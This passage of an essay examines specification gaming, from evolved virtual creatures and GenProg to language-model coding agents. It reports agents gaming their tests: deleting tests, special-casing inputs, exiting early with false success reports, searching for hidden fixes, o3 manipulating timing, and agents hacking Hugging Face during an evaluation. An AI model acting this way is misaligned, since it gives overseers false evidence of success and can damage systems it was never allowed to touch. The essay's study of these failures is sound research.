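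Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, built on this work with creatures controlled by neural networks and an algorithm based on NEAT. He also tried to evolve jumping, and his first fitness function was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it also produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. So he switched to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the new creatures, long poles with a few large blocks on top, scored almost ten times as much. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

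The table compares the two measures with a third, the greatest gap between the ground and whichever part is lowest at the time. The tower and pole sizes are invented, and all values are in centimetres.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest point of the block that started lowest | Greatest gap under the whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 | 0 | 0 |
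| Tumbling pole, 70 cm tall | 60 | 70 | 1 |

Only the third measure ranks the jumper first. But Sims's creatures that knocked their corners together would also score well on it, because a fault in the simulator lifted their whole bodies off the ground. So a designer who chooses the right measure may still need to fix the simulator.

### What each repair costs

The results for the tumbling poles looked very good, and nobody noticed the mistake until somebody watched them. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly. Watching each of 1,000 networks in a single generation for one minute would take almost 17 hours, so people mostly watch the winners. Judging the solutions can also require expertise. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geology.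 The best maps scored very well, but an expert saw that they showed chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept.

Observers can also mistake a valid solution for an exploit. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for a signal-switching problem, but the rules seemed too short to be correct. The team suspected an exploit, tested every possible case, and found that the rules worked. Few games are small enough to test this completely.

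Randomising the test takes little effort, and it was enough in the food-and-poison experiment, where shuffling the objects removed the pattern. Randomising worked less well for Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that was faster than its parent. At first the test always used the same inputs, and programs evolved that passed by not copying themselves when they received those inputs.

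Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same range as in the normal environment. This helped, but some programs began to vary their behaviour, only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying. Suppose a program performs them with probability p. It has a 1 − p chance of passing the test by not performing them, and then a p chance of benefiting outside the test. The chance of both is p(1 − p), which peaks at 25 per cent when p = ½. If each mutant has to pass ten independent tests, the peak falls to about 3.5 per cent, at p = 1/11. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the trick much less rewarding but does not remove it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program as soon as it outpaced its ancestors, so the check took place in the normal environment.

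When a simulator's physics is wrong, patching it addresses the cause but can also restrict legitimate solutions. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with very few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed the cells back out, giving the robots free energy that they used to move by vibrating. The repair damped contact with the ground, changed how the program chose the time step, and raised the minimum robot size, which also ruled out any smaller robots that might have moved without exploiting the error.

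Correcting an objective removes only the faults that somebody has found. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

Designers can also add measures, and sometimes this works very well. Peter Bentley evolved tables by separately rewarding a flat top, the ability to stay upright under a load, and low weight. One of the tables was built and stayed in use for nearly two decades. A missing measure can spoil an otherwise excellent design. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as earlier ones by the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy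 Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, added a battery to their simulator and counted energy use in the fitness, because a robot that wastes energy has little practical value.

Each new measure needs a weight, however, and a badly chosen weight can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose that fitness is speed minus c times energy use, and that a robot walks at 2 metres per second using 10 units of energy. Standing still uses no energy and scores 0. Walking scores 1 if c is 0.1 but −0.5 if c is 0.25, so the larger weight favours standing still. Adding a limit can also create a loophole. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, scores a repaired program by how many tests it passes. When researchers capped the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

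Another option is to keep one measure out of training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds with a performance function that measures whether the agent behaved as intended, and the agent never receives its output. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for language-model agents that write software. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

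Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, but it may include honest mistakes. An agent that writes each feature correctly but overlooks how two of them interact would also do worse on the hidden tests. Designers can overfit to the hidden tests if they keep changing the reward until the score on those tests rises.

### How capable systems differ

An evolved network acquires an exploit only if mutation produces it and it raises the score. Suppose an exploit requires ten specific actions in a row, with four options at each step and no points until the end. Random play would find it about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). A language-model agent that can read the program that grades it might work out the sequence and succeed on the first attempt. Exploits that blind search would almost never find are therefore a realistic concern with such agents.

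The same knowledge could also prevent exploits. A language model can often identify a trick as something the user did not want, whereas a tumbling pole has no information about what its designer meant by jumping. This difference comes from the network, not the training algorithm. When researchers fine-tune a language model with an evolution strategy, the mutations are still random, but they act on a network that can already process language.

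The rewards also differ between Atari games and language models. An Atari game's scoring rules stay the same, and a programmer can inspect them. For language models, developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand whose reward came from human judgements of video clips. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the people judging the clips mistook this for grasping. A reward model can also be wrong about situations unlike those it was trained on, as the learned copy of *Doom* was.

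More human judgements can correct such errors, but only after somebody notices them, which is hard because a reward model has no short list of rules to check. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, another version of Skalse and colleagues' paper on hackable rewards, warns that a learned reward may overlook side effects or encourage an agent to seek power.

Finally, researchers can reset a game. The tumbling poles used only some computing time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers often assume an agent's actions can't change the reward itself. They think this is true of an agent confined to a simulator but not of one that acts in the real world, where the reward is stored on a computer or in somebody's head. Their example is a navigation system meant to satisfy its users, which could give them good directions or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

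GenProg shows that even a small experiment can break this assumption. In one project, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. Some programs began to get perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the test gave any program full marks when the files were missing. The protection therefore comes from limiting what the agent can reach, and a simulator helps only if it does this. The researchers could restore their files and start again, but an agent with access to a company's systems may delete something that has no copy or send a message that can't be taken back.

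### Testing the extrapolation

A failure in a toy environment might support any of four claims about a more capable system: that a similar failure is possible, that it would have the same cause, that it would be about as common, and that it would do about as much harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and recent studies of language models allow a rough check of all four.

The claim about possibility holds up best. In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. Its repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists the known ways for coding agents to cheat their tests, which include deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a report of success. These resemble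 the empty list and the deleted files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes other shortcuts aimed at the evaluator. The evaluation organisation METR had reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model manipulated measurements such as timing, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* records similar behaviour in its own tasks.

A single toy case can show that a sensible-looking test and an ordinary search can be enough to produce the failure. They do not always produce it, and Bentley's tables are an example where they did not.

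The claim about causes is partly true. Gui ran each coding model three times on each of 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux. The original developers had long since fixed these problems, but Gui removed the later versions of the code and blocked the network, so the models could not find the fixes. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. The models typically tried to solve the problem themselves first, then searched the project's history for the official fix when they got stuck. They rarely searched on easy problems.

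Falling over was easier for virtual creatures to evolve than walking, and finding an existing fix is easier for models than working out a new one. In both cases, the exploit appears where the measure accepts it and the intended solution is harder. But the models knew where software projects keep old versions and could look there deliberately, and no one could have predicted the particular places they searched from the virtual-creature experiments.

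Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that accidentally left the answer accessible, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. That is plausible, since a search that often found the fix would have earned reward. However, Gui did not vary the models' training, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Some of the searches are also hard to classify. Gui counts searching installed packages for a newer copy of the code as reward hacking, but a programmer fixing a missing file might search the same packages for ordinary reasons.

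Repairing the rules can also fail to stop a model from exploiting them. When the model that Liu and colleagues trained found a loophole in a set of rules, their program added a patch that banned it. The model then found subtler loopholes, and the process never settled, much as new faults kept appearing in the carbon model. This was partly a result of how the experiment assigned rewards. A strategy that broke a patch earned nothing, and a valid strategy earned extra reward for beating the previous best outcome, so training kept pushing the model to find something new. A regulator who closes a loophole may not face an opponent with that incentive.

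Results from toy games are almost no help in predicting how often a capable system will exploit its reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave many models the same kinds of task, and the exploit rate ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9 per cent. If the rate varies this much among language models, there is no reason to expect evolved Atari players to match any of them.

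As with the short-answer runs, a small sample can contain no exploits even if the true rate is above zero. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. Suppose the hardest tasks make up 5 per cent of a model's work, and it searches for the answer on half of them but on only 1 in 200 of the others. It then searches on about 3 per cent of all its tasks, but a study that used only the hardest tasks would report 50 per cent. Gui chose tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the near-universal searching in that study does not estimate the rate in everyday programming.

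This also complicates comparisons between older and newer models. If models look for shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, a better model will look for them less often on a fixed set of tasks because it gets stuck less often. It might be just as inclined to look for them on problems at the limit of its ability. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for larger models, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that larger models write better software.

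The claim about harm is the weakest, because harm depends on what the agent can reach and what people rely on it for, and a score in a closed simulator measures neither. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved simulated aircraft brakes that got perfect scores by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded it as zero. This was harmless in the simulation, but on a real aircraft carrier it could have killed the pilot. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) first described this as an attempt to get the test's answers, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

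### Early warning or a different problem?

Some researchers treated the toy cases as a warning before language models could write software. Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed reward hacking as a safety problem in 2016, and by 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. A fuller description of the task would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues remark that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

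They argue that the problem is likely to grow as algorithms improve. When the reward is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may miss the loophole and end up close to what the designer wanted, while a strong one finds it. They also think simulator bugs are relevant outside simulators, because the underlying mistake is the designer's false assumption about the world. A designer of a real traffic system could make the same mistake by assuming that its software has no security holes.

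The opposite view is that systems that understand instructions change the problem. The robot arm misplaced the block because a formula was the only way to instruct it. A person can ask a language model to put the red block on the blue one without having to add that turning the block over does not count. The designer can also explain the purpose, ask the model to describe its plan, and have another model check whether the result makes sense, none of which was possible with Sims's creatures.

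One reply is that training can reward a model for something other than what it understands. Gui reports that some models recognised that they were in a sandboxed benchmark and kept looking for the answer. Liu and colleagues never asked their model to find loopholes, but rewarding it for good outcomes was enough to make it find them. They also found that models' safeguards responded mainly to openly harmful requests and seldom to requests that only asked for the best outcome.

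These examples are less conclusive than they look. Liu and colleagues asked for a high-scoring strategy within the written rules, and a strategy that exploits a loophole satisfies that request. Gui describes a model prompted to act as a coding agent, reason step by step and use its tools. A good programmer would understand that the job was to write the fix, but a model could search for an existing one without breaking any of those instructions. A clearer test would state the purpose and forbid the shortcut, then measure how often models took it anyway.

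The spread of exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is better evidence, and it counts against a strong version of either view. All of those models could read their instructions, yet one exploited almost 14 per cent of its tasks, so understanding is not enough to prevent exploits. Nor does capability make them inevitable, since two of the most successful models had no recorded exploits. Some part of how developers train their models seems to make a large difference, but we can't identify it from experiments with virtual creatures.

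The early-warning view also benefits from hindsight. With 60 assorted examples on a list, almost any later failure will resemble one of them. The deleted target files are stronger evidence, because a search found a solution that deleted the files used to grade it, years before coding agents deleted their tests. But few people could have predicted that this example would matter most.

Lehman and colleagues propose using digital evolution to train people who design rewards, a use that depends less on how well the results carry over. They observe that experienced researchers get better at predicting how a fitness function will go wrong, although new experiments still surprise them. The experiments can be run quickly. In 1994, Sims needed about three hours on a 32-processor machine to evolve 300 creatures for 100 generations. A student today can write a fitness function for jumping, watch what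 it produces, and see the same afternoon what the function failed to specify.
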